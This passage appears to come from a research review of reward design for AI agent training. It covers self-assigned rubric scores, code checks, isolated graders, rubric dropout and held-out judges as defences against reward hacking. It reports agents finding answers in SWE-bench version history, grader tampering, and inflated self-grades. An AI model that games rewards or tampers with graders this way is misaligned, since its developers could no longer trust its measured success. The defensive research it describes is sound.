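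The task as a whole is the root of this tree of subtasks, and the environment checks whether it succeeded. This root reward anchors the system in three places:

- It is the only reward for the agent at the top of the tree.
- It multiplies the credit for delegating. A handover that covers three of the four smallest subtasks earns 0.75 if the whole task succeeds and 0 if it fails.
- It sets the baseline for subtasks. A subtask's advantage is its self-assigned score minus the average root reward of other attempts at the same task.

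The baseline only weakly corrects for inflated self-assigned scores. If a quarter of the other attempts succeed, a subtask with a self-assigned score of 0.9 gets an advantage of 0.65 even when the attempt it belongs to fails.

To train rubric writing, the team runs the same subtask several times, and a program or an outside judge labels each run a success or a failure. The model earns a reward for writing a rubric that scores the successes above the failures. The team leaves the root reward out of this training because the same weights write the rubrics and do the work, so scores could rise because the rubrics became easier.

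They tested the method with Qwen3-4B on two simulated worlds. The environment decides the success rates below, so inflated self-grades can't raise them directly:

| Reward for subtasks | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail from a program or outside judge | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Self-grading, no training in rubric writing | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Self-grading, rubric writing trained on verified results | 74.8% | 60.3% |
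| The same, plus credit for delegation | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Self-grading didn't collapse even when the model wasn't trained to write rubrics, perhaps because the root reward limited the damage. But on TextWorld-Sync, it did no better than the outside judge until verified results had shaped the rubrics. Success on TextCraft-Synth fell from 74.8% to 65.8% when the team also rewarded rubrics for spreading scores widely, whether or not better work got the higher scores. Verified results therefore seem to matter more than who does the grading. The team tested one small model in two synthetic environments, and they acknowledge that self-assigned scores could still diverge from real success.

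### Evidence for the defences

**Code checks.** Code can replace the judge wherever a requirement is exact, as it does for most details in Gaia2. *Lean4AgenticRL* also uses code to detect empty tool calls, such as repeated commands and commands that do nothing. These checks can only lower the reward, so an agent can't gain points by passing them. They also catch only the patterns that someone listed. The trained models beat their base models by 9.9 points on average, but that gain also reflects a new planning system and other changes, so it doesn't measure the effect of the checks alone.

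Grading code that checks only outcomes can also be exploited. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) cites agents that found answers in the version history of SWE-bench projects. The paper's main defence is to copy only the expected output files into a fresh environment and grade them there, so the agent can't tamper with the grader. Repeated rounds of attack and repair then made attacks succeed less often, while largely preserving credit for honest work. Grading in a separate environment doesn't help when the agent can find the answer in its own workspace.

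*Lean4AgenticRL* limits how much the score for intermediate stages can change the reward, so that the outcome matters more. An attempt gets 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the stage score can add or subtract at most 0.5 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. Before penalties, every step of a successful attempt therefore gets at least 0.5, and every step of a failed one gets at most −0.8. This means a high stage score can't lift a failed attempt above a successful one in the same group. When every attempt in a group fails, only the stage scores and penalties differ, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the 0.2 limit. The code penalties are then the main protection against misleading stage scores.

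When no program can check the outcome, a partial substitute is to group the criteria and count a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with its medical criteria and recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Its full method rewrites each group and adds a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

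*Proof-of-Use* makes agents cite the search results they rely on. It then replaces a cited result with irrelevant text and rewards the agent if it becomes less confident in the evidence. On one set of multi-step questions, the *Proof-of-Use* agent had an F1 of 68.3, compared with 61.2 for an agent with the same tools and an ordinary reward. Some of the difference may be because the *Proof-of-Use* agent started by imitating GPT-5's solutions.

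**Changing the rubric during training.** *Rubric Dropout* ignores random criteria at each step, so no shortcut raises the score every time. Dropping about half of the criteria raised Qwen3-8B's average score from the independent judge, measured over the last 200 steps, from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The scores still declined after their peak, but more slowly.

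Writing new criteria as the agent changes might catch unforeseen exploits, but there is little evidence that it does. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite task rubrics from each new group of attempts, and these rubrics did about as well as a fixed list when both used ordinary credit. The self-grading experiments suggest that updates help when verified results guide them and can do harm otherwise.

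**Held-out judges.** A judge that never supplies the reward shows when to stop training, though it doesn't prevent exploitation. Stopping at that point may work better than dropout, the remedy *Rubric Dropout* proposes. Without dropout, the held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, above the late averages with dropout. These peaks are slightly inflated because the same judge's scores were used both to choose and to measure them. The held-out judge, Sonnet, costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so the team used it only every 20 steps.

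Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. When this likelihood stops rising relative to the likelihood with the rubric, training has probably stopped helping. In their four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did. Neither this signal nor a held-out judge with the same rubric reliably detects what the rubric omits, so developers also need people, or a program that checks the outcome, to grade some attempts without the rubric.
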